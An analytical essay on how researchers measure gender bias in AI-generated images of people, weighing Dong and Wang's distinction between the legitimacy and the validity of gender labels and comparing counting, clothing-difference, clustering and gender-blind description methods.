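Some defenders object that a one-off audit doesn't change any model. Gupta and Brown's count, for instance, had no effect on the four versions of Stable Diffusion they tested, which were already public. For such studies, the objection refutes the claim about training, leaving only the less certain claim about authority. The objection is less convincing when a company uses a measure repeatedly to judge its own progress, as OpenAI said it would with entropy. A single audit can also become a benchmark if other researchers use its prompts and classifier to test their corrections.

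Another objection is that a label merely records norms that viewers already hold, but those norms can still become stronger. The control group in Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment already associated many jobs with one gender, and pictures still strengthened such associations. The objection is most convincing when the raters come from the pictures' real audience, because their labels then add no norms that the audience lacks. It is less convincing for a classifier that labels short-haired women as men when most viewers don't.

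Not counting would also leave gender norms in place. Without counts, it would be harder to show that generators draw almost only men as engineers, a pattern that itself reinforces a norm. Dong and Wang reject gender prediction in principle, but they also say that researchers should weigh its harms against the harms of leaving discrimination unexamined. This is a good reason not to stop measuring altogether, but it doesn't justify a forced choice between two labels, because a count can include an "unclear" category.

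## Whether an objectionable measurement can still be valid

A gender label can rest on norms that many people reject and still match what viewers see in a picture. Some researchers say that gender-prediction software is wrong, while others in the same field use it to uncover discrimination. Dong and Wang think both groups have a point because "wrong" has two meanings. It can mean that a label is illegitimate, because it doesn't deserve the authority people give it, or that a measurement is invalid, because it doesn't support the claim that researchers draw from it. They conclude that predicting gender is always illegitimate to some degree, but that researchers can sometimes use the predictions to measure discrimination validly.

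### The argument, premise by premise

1. People have authority over their own gender, including a claim to have others recognise it.
2. A gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender.
3. Every gender prediction does this to some degree, because it assigns a gender to someone, strengthens norms about how men and women look, or strengthens the categories themselves.
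4. Some discrimination depends on the gender that other people perceive, not on gender identity.
5. Software can estimate perceived gender, so researchers can use it to measure that discrimination.
6. They are justified in doing so only if they can't get the benefit in another reasonable way and they keep the harm to a minimum.

Using an illegitimate label is therefore sometimes permissible. Dong and Wang borrow an idea from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that restricting a right always needs a justification, and violates the right only when it lacks one. A researcher may use an illegitimate label as far as a good purpose requires, but never as evidence against a person's own account. If Sam, the nonbinary doctor with cropped hair and a tie, says "I'm not a man", a classifier's output is no reason to doubt it.

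The argument also depends on a distinction between prediction and imputation. Gender prediction is any inference of gender from other information, such as a face or a name. Imputation usually means filling in missing data, but Dong and Wang use the word for predictions that researchers make only to audit or describe something, and from which they draw conclusions only about groups or structures. A hospital that runs staff photographs through a classifier to decide whom to address as "Mr" is predicting gender but not imputing it. A researcher who uses the same classifier on the same photographs to check whether women get fewer promotions is imputing gender.

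The difference lies in how a tool is used, so a tool made for one purpose can easily serve the other. Dong and Wang give the example of a method that estimates race from surnames and addresses. Its developers wanted to study racial disparities in US healthcare, but advertisers could use it to target individuals.

Dong and Wang illustrate the independence of legitimacy and validity with four ways of studying gender disparities at work.

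| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Using self-reported gender identity to measure pay differences | Using self-reported gender identity to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
| Illegitimate | Estimating perceived gender from online photos to measure discrimination by online recruiters | Estimating perceived gender from online photos to measure pay differences |

A recruiter who sees only Sam's photograph reacts to the gender they perceive, so the gender Sam reports on a form would be the wrong data for studying that recruiter. The pay examples are less clear, because an employer who underpays someone may also be reacting to perceived gender.

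Dong and Wang also give a political reason for not calling all imputation invalid. In 2013, a US consumer protection agency used estimates of borrowers' race to detect disparities in car loans, and opponents of its regulations attacked the method as statistically invalid. Rejecting all imputation would make such attacks easier. This risk is a good reason to find out which imputed measurements are valid, but it isn't evidence that any are.

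### Two kinds of sexism

Dong and Wang explain what imputation can and can't measure using the trans writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional and oppositional sexism. Traditional sexism treats women and femininity as inferior to men and masculinity. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and gay people. One person can face both, and Serano describes being dismissed for her femininity as well as for failing to conform.

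Imputation is better suited to measuring traditional sexism, because much of that sexism depends on how others perceive a person's gender. A street harasser who takes a nonbinary person for a woman harasses them as a woman. Dong and Wang consider imputation both unsuitable and harmful for measuring oppositional sexism.

If an audit of AI-generated images of doctors finds 17 men and 3 women, that is evidence of traditional sexism, because women are mostly missing. If all 20 figures look conventionally masculine or feminine, people like Sam, who look neither, are missing too. A count with two labels can't show this second absence, which is closer to oppositional sexism.

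However, counting men and women only partly captures traditional sexism, which is also directed at femininity. A generator asked for doctors could draw ten men and ten women, all with short hair and dark suits. Its bias score would be perfect, although none of the doctors looked feminine.

Norms about how women should look can also distort the count of women, because several classifiers mislabel short-haired women more often than long-haired ones. Dong and Wang acknowledge that imputation is often invalid for the same reasons that it is illegitimate. Researchers who want to measure traditional sexism with a classifier therefore have to show that the classifier recognises women who don't fit these norms.

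### Testing an audit of generated doctors

Dong and Wang take their account of validity from measurement theory, which social scientists developed for things that nobody can observe directly, such as social class. *Position*, by Wallach, Desai and colleagues including Wang (2025), applies this theory to generative AI and separates four levels of a measurement. An audit of doctors could fill them in as follows.

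| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept, with all its possible meanings | Gender bias in pictures of doctors |
| Systematized concept, one explicit definition | How far the share of figures that secondary-school pupils take for women differs from half |
| Measurement instrument | A panel of pupils, the question they answer, and the formula for the score |
| Measurement | 15% women, or 35 percentage points below half |

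Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, without explicitly defining the concept. "Gender bias" then means, in effect, whatever a particular classifier and formula return. An explicit definition also lets more people join the debate. Sam could object that the definition in the table ignores figures who look like neither men nor women, an objection that would be much harder to raise by inspecting a classifier's code.

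In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe seven kinds of evidence for validity and stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Dong and Wang concentrate on three of them.

**Content validity** is the extent to which a measurement covers everything that belongs to the concept and nothing that doesn't. Income alone is a poor measure of social class because it leaves out wealth and education. The count of doctors covers the narrow definition in the table well, provided the pupils see the whole pictures, but it doesn't cover "gender bias" in general. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that once a user asks for a woman, there is nothing left to count, but the generator may still draw her posing where it would draw a man working. A classifier that treats a smile as a sign of a woman has the other fault of including something that doesn't belong.

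**Convergent validity** is the extent to which a measurement agrees with other, validated measurements of the same thing. For studies of real people, Dong and Wang suggest comparing results based on imputed gender with results based on self-reports. Generated faces can't provide self-reports, so the best available comparison is with the judgments of the people who will see the pictures.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, and the agreement would hide the shared mistake. Two gender classifiers could likewise agree that a short-haired doctor is a man because both were trained on photographs in which most short-haired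 people were men. Lyu and colleagues compared seven classifiers with two human annotators, which is better evidence than agreement between classifiers, although two people can't represent every audience.

**Consequential validity** concerns the effects of using a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach ask how the measurement shapes the world, and whether that is the world we want. After an audit of generated doctors, a company might show more women. A developer might also train a generator against a classifier, which could give the women longer hair and more lipstick. Wallach and colleagues add that choosing which groups to study gives other groups lower priority. An audit of men and women therefore gives lower priority to everyone else.

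### Is a label on a generated face illegitimate at all?

Dong and Wang's criterion for illegitimacy concerns people's ability to determine their own gender. A generated image of a doctor has no such ability for a label to restrict. Dong and Wang accept that the label misgenders nobody, but they argue that it still strengthens norms and categories that limit real people.

The claim therefore needs a different kind of support for generated faces than for real people. When a classifier labels Sam's photograph "man", the label is illegitimate on principle, because Sam has authority over Sam's gender and the classifier assigns the label without regard to it. No experiment is necessary. For a generated face, the claim depends on whether labelling the picture makes it harder for people like Sam to have their gender respected. That is plausible, but no study described here has tested it. Dong and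 Wang's "always" is well supported for real people, if one accepts their principle, but remains a hypothesis for generated faces.

Critics could reply that assigning gender labels is objectionable whatever its effects, because even a correct prediction relies on the assumption that an observer can predict gender. This is a serious objection to software that claims to detect who is a woman, but a weaker one to a researcher's report that viewers took 17 figures for men. The researcher claims only that viewers read a gender from the pictures, which is true whether or not they should have done so.

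The definition of prediction is also so broad that it includes giving a gender to invented people and even to objects. By this definition, a child who calls a toy bear "he" is making a gender prediction. If almost everything people say about gender is illegitimate to some degree, whether a researcher should run an audit has to depend on how illegitimate the audit is.

The harm of assigning a gender label to a generated face seems small, unless someone reuses the tool on real people. Lyu and colleagues published the code for their study, and a labelling method like their CLIP-Enhance can also label real faces. The risk of reuse is more concrete than a general effect on norms, and researchers can reduce it by controlling who gets the tools they build. It is a weaker objection to audits that use existing software such as DeepFace, because anyone can already download that software.

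### Can consequences be kept apart from validity?

Dong and Wang first describe validity as how well a prediction measures a concept, which is a factual matter. They then include consequential validity among their criteria and connect it to legitimacy, which makes validity and legitimacy hard to separate. If an illegitimate label always does some harm, and harm from using a measurement counts against its validity, then illegitimacy always makes a measurement less valid.

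Jacobs and Wallach support this broader view of validity, following Samuel Messick. He argued that a measurement's consequences are fundamental to its validity, partly because measurements change how people understand the thing measured. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that nobody should use a measurement where doing so would compromise values we want to uphold. They also write that inferring characteristics such as race or gender is "fraught" and will probably compromise those values, even when researchers assess validity carefully.

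Together, these two statements come close to a ban on imputing the gender of real people. They are hard to reconcile with Dong and Wang's conclusion, even though it rests on an account of validity taken from the same paper. They apply less strongly to generated faces, because Jacobs and Wallach are discussing people whose own answers about their gender would be the ideal data.

One way to keep the distinction is to say that harm lowers validity without destroying it. Dong and Wang's claim would then be that an illegitimate measurement can be valid enough to be useful. But "validity" would then cover both whether a measurement is accurate and whether it leads to harm. Suppose an audit finds that 85% of a generator's doctors look like men, and the figure matches what pupils see. A developer then uses the same classifier to train a more stereotyped generator. On the broad view, this makes the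 audit less valid, even though the 85% figure is still correct.

Dong and Wang's own example needs the narrower meaning of validity, which excludes consequences. They imagine an oppressive state whose software accurately identifies members of a group so that the state can mistreat them, and they say that the software's validity may not be in doubt even though its authority is illegitimate. If consequences counted, the mistreatment would be a reason to doubt the validity. Wallach and colleagues note that consequential validity has "a very different focus" from the other kinds. It therefore seems better to keep Dong and Wang's distinction by asking separately whether the number is right and whether anyone should collect or use it.

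In one case, the harm from gender labels would raise a classifier's convergent validity. If viewers learned from labelled pictures that cropped hair means a man, more of them would call figures like Sam men, and a classifier that already did so would agree with them more often. Researchers could detect this by showing the same unconventional faces to new raters every few years.

### What viewers see

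Keyes, whose study of gender classifiers did much to start this debate, argues that better design could not solve the problem. Dong and Wang quote Keyes's view that it is "a contradiction in terms" for a system to define someone's gender without their consent and still be trans-inclusive. They agree that a system that defines gender without consent is illegitimate, but think it can still provide useful measurements.

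Keyes objects to defining a person's gender without their consent. A generated doctor isn't a person, so this objection doesn't rule out labelling the picture. But Keyes is right that a picture can't show whether a figure viewers take for a woman is transgender or cisgender. Even an accurate classifier therefore couldn't count how many of a generator's doctors are transgender.

Researchers who run audits can defend their labels by arguing that representation depends on what viewers see. If pupils see pictures of 17 men and 3 women in a profession, they see a mostly male profession, even though none of the figures has a gender identity. Dong and Wang largely accept this, because perceived gender is the only gender a generated figure can have. The labels are also more directly connected to the result than in many other studies. A researcher studying promotions needs promotion records as well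 as gender labels, whereas in an audit of who appears in a set of pictures, the count of perceived men and women is itself the result.

This defence justifies measuring perceived gender, but not allowing only two answers. Dong and Wang describe how a woman or a nonbinary person can walk into a computer science conference and feel like the only one there, without knowing anyone else's gender identity. They consider the feeling justified because it responds to what the person can see. Sam, who is also a viewer, could feel the same when looking at 20 conventional doctors. If the reason for counting is what viewers see, researchers should also record how often viewers see someone who isn't clearly a man or a woman.

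### Caveats that change nothing

Many researchers briefly acknowledge the problem with using two gender labels, then use them anyway. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, measured how common this is in research on language technology. They read 126 papers collected in 2020 and 50 more from 2020 and 2021. In about a fifth of the first group and about a third of the second, the researchers acknowledged that gender isn't binary but didn't extend their methods to match. Most of these acknowledgements were in footnotes or limitations sections.

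Methods also improved from a low starting point, with the share of papers that considered only men and women falling from 94% to 82%. One paper used two categories to stay compatible with existing datasets, but said readers shouldn't take this as a rejection of nonbinary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that using only two categories clearly is a rejection.

Audits of image generators contain similar caveats.

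| Audit | What the researchers acknowledge | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | Classifying two genders by appearance perpetuates stereotypes | Use two labels and discard uncertain images |
| Lyu and colleagues | Gender is a broad spectrum | Restrict the score to men and women |
| Gupta and Brown | The labels stand for perceived gender, not self-identified gender | Report the share of "male subjects" |

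Lyu and colleagues warn in their introduction that neglecting minority genders may deepen unfairness, but in a footnote they limit the study to two genders, partly "for the sake of simplicity" and partly because the classifiers they tested support only two. The classifiers' limitation is a good reason to use two genders when comparing them, but it doesn't apply to the human annotators, who could choose "others", for example for a nonbinary figure. The published shares of male, female and low-quality images add up to 100%, so the annotators apparently used that option rarely or never.

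Gupta and Brown's caveat that the labels refer to "perceived gender" is more useful than the conclusions suggest, because it clarifies what the number means and makes the claim easier to defend. But the caveat appears in the methods section, while the abstract says that 76.4% of the images "show male subjects". Someone who reads only the abstract will learn that DeepFace classified the images, but not that its labels stand for perceived gender.

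A caveat helps if it limits the claim, and helps more if it explains what stopped the researchers from doing better. Stating that gender is a spectrum changes neither the method nor the meaning of the result. Devinney and colleagues quote a paper with a more useful explanation: its method relied on "he" and "she" and couldn't easily handle the singular "they", and the data contained too few examples of other pronouns. Later researchers can tell from this what to fix.

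Seshadri and colleagues leave out a nonbinary label to avoid misrepresenting a marginalised group, but they could still have reported how many clear faces their filter removed. Chakraborty and colleagues note that their correction, which averages the "man" and "woman" versions of a prompt, would also work mathematically with more than two versions, which at least gives researchers an experiment to run.

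### What the recommendations would change

Dong and Wang think these acknowledgements are inadequate and recommend changes to the measurements themselves. They wrote the recommendations mainly with real people in mind, so some are more useful for generated faces than others.

Researchers should use a narrow concept of gender, measuring it as particular people perceive it in a particular setting, such as pupils looking at a textbook, instead of treating it as a fixed property. This is the most useful of the recommendations, because many auditors write "perceived" without specifying by whom. The drawback is that the result applies to fewer situations. Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, so pictures for a hospital website would need a different panel of viewers.

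Dong and Wang object to predicting gender from facial measurements, partly because people have little control over the shape of their faces. They would rather include clothes, make-up and hairstyle, which people can choose. This reason doesn't apply to generated figures, which haven't chosen anything. But Dong and Wang also argue that viewers use more than the face, and that reason does apply. A program that labels generated figures should therefore use these other cues too, because cropping each picture to the face removes evidence that viewers have.

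A label that relies on long hair and lipstick may match viewers' perceptions better, but it follows the norms that critics object to. The background raises the same problem. Girrbach and colleagues cropped their images so that a kitchen couldn't influence the label. But if a kitchen makes viewers more likely to see an unclear figure as a woman, a label based on the cropped image is a less accurate record of what they perceive. A researcher could collect labels for both versions and report the difference to show how much the setting affects the label.

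One recommendation is to report results for groups of faces rather than for individual faces, because a group result depends less on any single label and leaves room for people to disagree about individuals. Audits of image generators already report the share of faces given each label, so the recommendation would change little beyond discouraging researchers from printing example faces captioned "man" or "woman".

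**Use continuous scores.** Classifiers usually produce a score before they return a label, and Dong and Wang recommend averaging the scores instead of counting the labels. If $s_i$ is the score for "man" on face $i$, the estimated share of men among $n$ faces is

$$\hat{m}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

Suppose a classifier scores 20 faces of doctors by the probability that each is a man, giving ten a score of 0.95, six a score of 0.60 and four a score of 0.10. Counting labels gives 16 men out of 20, or 80%. Keeping only the faces with a label probability of at least 0.9, as Seshadri and colleagues did, leaves 10 men out of 14, or 71%. Averaging the scores gives 67.5%, mainly because each of the six uncertain faces adds 0.60 to the count of men instead of 1.

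The average is accurate only if the scores are calibrated, so that viewers see a man 60% of the time in generated faces that score 0.60. There is no reason to assume this. FairFace learned from majority labels, which don't record how the votes split. CLIP's scores depend on a multiplier, usually about 100. A picture that scores 88% for "man" with a multiplier of 100 would score 73% with a multiplier of 50, although its label would be the same.

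Dong and Wang cite studies in which continuous scores brought results closer to those from self-reported data, but they add that this depends on calibration, which researchers can test by collecting real data. For generated faces, that data would be votes from the intended viewers. Even when the scores are calibrated, their average can hide the differences that matter for oppositional sexism, because 20 androgynous doctors and an even mix of conventional men and women both average 50%. Researchers should therefore publish the spread of the scores as well as the average.

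None of these improvements is enough to justify an audit by Dong and Wang's standards. They start from the Belmont Report, a 1979 set of US research ethics guidelines, and ask researchers to maximise benefits and minimise harms. A valid measurement isn't a benefit in itself, and it may achieve nothing if nobody learns or changes anything because of it. Gupta and Brown say the male majority they found corroborates an earlier audit of 150 occupations, so another count of that kind adds little. Their comparison of four versions of Stable Diffusion was new, and it could help people choose between them. But Dong and Wang also require that no reasonable alternative exists. If researchers could make the same comparison without deciding which figures look like men, the gender labels would fail that condition even if they were all accurate.

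## Ways to measure without assigning a gender

A method without gender labels can replace counting the men and women in generated images of doctors only if it can show whether the generator leaves women out. It would be more useful than a count if it could also show whether the generator draws all the women alike, since a set with equal numbers of men and women can still consist of stereotypes.

### Comparing clothes

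Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, call it "fundamentally inappropriate" to measure bias by classifying generated people into genders, because nobody should determine a person's gender from appearance alone. They put the gender in the prompt instead and recorded how the clothes changed:

1. They combined "A woman" and "A man" with 16 contexts, such as "sitting at a table", and generated five images for each prompt, or 80 for each gender.
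2. For each image and each of 15 items of clothing, they asked three paid workers a question such as "Do you see a person in a dress?" and took the majority answer.
3. For each item, they subtracted its frequency in the "man" images from its frequency in the "woman" images.
4. They averaged the sizes of these differences, ignoring their direction.

If $f_{w,j}$ and $f_{m,j}$ are the shares of "woman" and "man" images that contain item $j$, the score for $n$ items is

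$$\text{GEP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|f_{w,j}-f_{m,j}\right|$$

A GEP ("gender presentation differences") score of 0.07 means that the two frequencies differ by 7 percentage points for the average item. In a second test, the prompt also named the item, as in "A man in boots standing on a skateboard".

| Generator | GEP, no clothing named | GEP, clothing named |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
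| DALL·E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The low score for CogView2 isn't good evidence that it treats men and women alike. The workers found fewer items of any kind in its pictures, and with 80 images for each gender, chance alone would produce a score of roughly 0.02. The differences in the last column are harder to dismiss. None of the generators could reliably draw a man in a dress, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion struggled to draw a woman in a tie.

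The workers agreed well about clothes, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.81. Zhang and colleagues also automated the measurement by training a small classifier for each item on CLIP's vectors for 96 sentences, half of which mentioned the item. The automatic version ranked the six scores in the table in the same order as the workers' answers did. It ranked the 15 items within a single test less reliably, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.73, so it is better for comparing generators than for finding out which clothes differ.

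Simply measuring CLIP's similarity between a picture and the word "jeans" worked less well, partly because the result depended on gender. The average difference in similarity between women in jeans and men in jeans was about a third as large as the difference between people with and without jeans. A measurement can therefore depend on gender even when it is meant to detect only clothing.

This method compares images of men and women that the user requested, so it doesn't directly measure who appears by default. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by generating 20 pictures each of "a lawyer", "a male lawyer" and "a female lawyer" with Stable Diffusion, then comparing how often suits, shirts, ties and glasses appeared. The lawyers generated without a specified gender differed from the male lawyers by 0.13 on average and from the female lawyers by 0.35. This suggests the generator's default lawyer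 is a man, but some of those lawyers could be women in ties. The same test might fail for doctors if the generator gives everyone a white coat and a stethoscope.

### Sorting pictures into clusters

To study who appears in AI-generated images, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, grouped the images by similarity without assigning genders. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 to generate 2,040 images from 68 prompts, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". Each prompt combined an ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person". BLIP, a vision-language model, turned each image into a vector while processing the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" An algorithm then grouped similar vectors into 24 clusters.

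The researchers next generated pictures for 146 professions, without naming a gender, and assigned each picture to a cluster. The largest cluster received 40.1% of these pictures. It consisted mainly of images from prompts for white people that specified "man" or no gender. The four main clusters in which "woman" was a common prompt word together received 25.5%.

To compare the generators, Luccioni and colleagues sorted the professions into five groups by women's share of each profession's US workforce. The table gives the percentage of pictures that fell into "woman" clusters.

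| Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The low figures for DALL·E 2 are strong evidence that it rarely drew anyone who resembled the people it drew when asked for a woman, even in professions with about as many women as men. But a picture's cluster depends on how the generators draw people when a prompt names their gender. If they nearly always draw women with long hair when asked for a woman, a short-haired woman doctor may end up in a "man" cluster. Several gender classifiers have the same weakness.

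Luccioni and colleagues also had software caption the pictures without asking it about gender. Gendered words such as "man" and "woman" still appeared in 97.7% of the captions, and no caption used "non-binary". When BLIP answered the question about appearance in a word or two, only 45.6% of its answers were gendered. For pictures of doctors, it usually answered "doctor".

### What came after 2023

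These early methods didn't replace counting, which Girrbach et al. and Cozot still used on a large scale in 2025. The models Zhang and Luccioni tested are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have built on both approaches.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, generated pictures in threes from the same random seed, using prompts that differed only in the word "person", "man" or "woman", and measured how similar the pictures were. In one test of Stable Diffusion 2.0, the "person" pictures had an average similarity of 0.581 to the "man" pictures and 0.545 to the "woman" pictures. The "person" pictures were also closer to the "man" pictures for all three versions of Stable Diffusion and all five sets of prompts. This suggests that "person" defaults to something closer to "man", but an average similarity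 can't be converted into a number of missing women.

Wu and colleagues found that objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for men and women, but objects the generator added often appeared at different rates. Children appeared more often in images from prompts for women, and baseball teams in images from prompts for men.

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) describes a test that doesn't require images of people. When asked for objects for particular groups, the generator Flux consistently produced rose gold laptops for women and charcoal gray sofas for men. Such a test can reveal a stereotype about women without anyone deciding what a woman looks like, but it can't show whether women are missing from images of doctors.

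### Gender-blind questions about what people are doing

In *Strike a POSE*, published in November 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues extended the comparison from clothes to almost everything visible in the picture. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ to generate images of men and women in 20 occupations, from electrician (2.9% women in the US) to hairdresser (92.1%). For each occupation and generator, they used 50 same-seed pairs in the main audit and 50 more to test corrections.

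Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, described each picture under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, attire, grooming and objects. The researchers instructed it to write "the person" and never mention gender, age, attractiveness or competence. They then grouped similar phrases into concepts, such as "looking at camera", producing a list of 533 to 599 concepts for each generator. They fixed this list before comparing men with women, so gender differences couldn't influence which concepts they chose. Gemini then marked each concept as present or absent in every picture.

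The gap for a concept is the share of women who have it minus the share of men. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured this gap in portraits with no occupation and subtracted it:

$$\text{role-specific gap}=\text{gap in the occupation}-\text{gap in plain portraits}$$

Suppose 50% of female doctors and 20% of male doctors smile, a gap of 30 points. If the gap in plain portraits is 25 points, being a doctor adds only 5 points.

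The generators tended to show men working and women posing only when the prompt named an occupation, so the researchers attribute the difference to the role rather than to gender alone. The gap tended to be larger in occupations with fewer women, and this pattern was statistically significant for three of the four generators. In three generators, the women were also younger relative to the men in better-paid jobs. The generators disagreed about which occupations had the largest gaps, so an audit of one is a poor guide to the details of another.

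No person checked Gemini's answers, but the researchers compared them with those of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, on 800 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The two sets of answers matched closely on whether someone was looking at the camera (a kappa of 0.92) and less closely on whether they were performing a task (0.65). In both sets, women performed tasks less often than men, but the gap was 6 points in Gemini's answers and 19 in Claude's. The researchers conclude that the gaps don't depend on the judge, which is true of their direction but not their size.

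### Giving men and women the same starting layout

A diffusion model determines most of a picture's layout in the first 10–25% of its steps. Early Attribute Marginalization, a correction by Chakraborty and colleagues, therefore averages the "man" and "woman" versions of the prompt only during the early steps. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it switched to the user's own prompt after 10 of 28 steps.

When the researchers used one gender's prompt for the early steps and the other's for the rest, three of the four generators produced the second gender in only 50–81% of pictures. When they used the average instead, the requested gender appeared in at least 95%. The study's main score for differences between men and women in pose, activity and objects fell by 79–97%. Generating a picture took about 1.2 times as much computation.

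After the correction, women were shown performing tasks 3 to 10 percentage points more often, but part of the gap closed because men were shown doing so less often. Differences in expression, clothing and jewellery fell by only 13–28% because these features form later, and jewellery on women became slightly more common. The correction also changed the perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs.

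The corrected women were also harder to recognise as women. When the researchers asked Claude what gender the figures appeared to be, it never gave the opposite of the requested gender, but it called some unclear.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Requested women called unclear | Requested men called unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 13% | 1% |
| Corrected pictures | 21% | 0.5% |

Claude may label someone a woman only when particular cues are present and otherwise default to a man, much as people did with the genderless drawings. The generator may also have drawn women with fewer clear cues, especially in work clothes. Settling this would require human raters. The choice of judge matters a great deal, because Gemini's labels matched the requested gender in every ordinary picture from the same generator.

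### Keeping a label but loosening it

Researchers can make smaller changes to standard labelling, the simplest of which is to allow the answer "unclear" and report how often it occurs. Claude's figures show how discarding the unclear answers can mislead. In a balanced set of 200 pictures requested as women and 200 requested as men, Claude would label about 174 as women, 198 as men and 28 as unclear. If a researcher discards the pictures labelled unclear, the share of women is 46.8%. For the corrected pictures, it is 44.3%, so the correction would seem to have made the balance worse, although the set still contains 200 of each.

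The researcher can include the unclear figures by reporting a range. In the ordinary pictures, between 43.5% and 50.5% of the figures could be women, depending on how viewers would see the unclear ones. In the corrected pictures, the range is 39.5% to 50.25%. Both ranges include the true value, and the second is wider because more of the figures are unclear.

A category such as "androgynous" needs a clear meaning. Dong and Wang describe a study of films that used this label both when the software was uncertain and when a scene included people of several genders. A high count would therefore be weak evidence that many characters looked androgynous.

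Viewers can also rate how masculine and how feminine a figure looks on two separate scales, as participants did for the faces of AI managers. Suppose one doctor has a beard and lipstick and gets 6 out of 7 on both scales, while another has few gendered features and gets 2 on both. A single scale from masculine to feminine would put both in the middle, but two scales distinguish them. The spread of the ratings also gives some idea of how varied the doctors are.

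Dong and Wang consider it presumptuous to call someone's appearance "more masculine", though less severe than calling the person a man. Researchers who use such ratings must also choose a cut-off to say how many of the doctors are women. The same is true of a classifier's continuous scores, unless the researchers average them.

### Does the generator draw the women alike?

The gap between women and men can be small even when the women all look alike. If a generator drew every doctor, male or female, with the same haircut, white coat and smile, the GEP score and the gaps in *Strike a POSE* would all be zero.

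The answers collected for these methods can also be used to measure variety. If a share $f$ of the requested women have a feature, two of them chosen at random differ in it with probability $2f(1-f)$. For example, if 95% of the female doctors have long hair, two of them differ in this feature 9.5% of the time, compared with 48% of the time if 60% have it. The published gaps in *Strike a POSE* leave out hair length and make-up, so they don't show whether the women shared these features.

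*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) describes a broader measure, the "homogeneity gap". Software turns each picture into a vector, and the researchers subtract the average similarity between pictures from different groups from the average similarity between pictures within a group. They studied race and had to classify the pictures first. For gender, a researcher could use the prompts "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" to define the groups, so nobody would have to judge gender from the pictures.

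A general similarity score can be misleading, because pictures may differ for reasons unrelated to the person. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* reports that images from the generator SDXL seemed varied partly because 56.4% of them broke the prompt's instructions, for example by including several products instead of one. It is safer to specify what should vary. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) did this by pairing each subject with a relevant feature, such as apples with colour, and having people judge the variety. A researcher could pair female doctors with hairstyle, make-up or age.

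Applied to generated doctors, the four approaches have different strengths.

| Method | Are women missing? | Are the women drawn alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing clothes (Zhang and colleagues) | Indirectly, by comparing "a doctor" with "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" | Yes, for the listed items, if the researchers report how often each appears among the women |
| Clusters (Luccioni and colleagues) | Yes, if the researchers treat some clusters as women | Partly, from how many clusters the requested women fall into |
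| Gender-blind questions (Chakraborty and colleagues) | No, because every prompt names a gender | Yes, if the researchers use the answers to compare women with one another |
| Looser labels | Yes, as a range | Partly, from the spread of the ratings |

### When a proxy becomes a gender label

Dong and Wang object that some of these methods only appear to avoid gender labels. A researcher who uses long hair or cluster membership as a substitute for gender is still classifying faces by gender.

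An invented example with ties illustrates this. Suppose ties appear in 90% of a generator's pictures of "a male doctor", 10% of "a female doctor" and 80% of "a doctor". A researcher could estimate that the share of men among the unspecified doctors is

$$\frac{0.80-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.875$$

This is the formula for correcting a classifier's errors, with a tie in place of the classifier. The estimate is accurate only if the men and women among the unspecified doctors wear ties at the same rates as the requested men and women. If the generator sometimes draws women with cropped hair and a tie, like Sam, the estimate counts them as men. The researcher never labelled a face, but the result depends on a norm about who wears ties.

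The objection also applies to *Stable Bias*. Luccioni and colleagues write that their clusters don't correspond to specific genders, but they compare the share of pictures in "woman" clusters with the share of women in the workforce. That comparison makes sense only if the clusters stand for women. One of the largest "woman" clusters also contained many pictures from prompts for non-binary people, so the comparison also counts figures that resemble those pictures as women.

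Dong and Wang still see an advantage in the clusters. Assigning a picture to a group of similar pictures is less direct than calling the figure a woman, so it may do less to make gender classification seem normal. But an indirect label is harder to check. A researcher can ask viewers whether a face looks like a woman's, but has no obvious question to ask them about cluster 15.

The objection is much weaker when the gender comes from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues explain that by "women" they mean images generated from a prompt containing "a woman", whatever the figures look like. They can therefore report that these figures rarely wear ties without inferring anyone's gender. Chakraborty and colleagues take a similar approach, but they use perceived gender to check that the generator drew what the prompt requested, and they leave pairs that fail this check out of their main score. This excludes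 images of requested women that the software can't recognise as women, although these may be among the least stereotyped.

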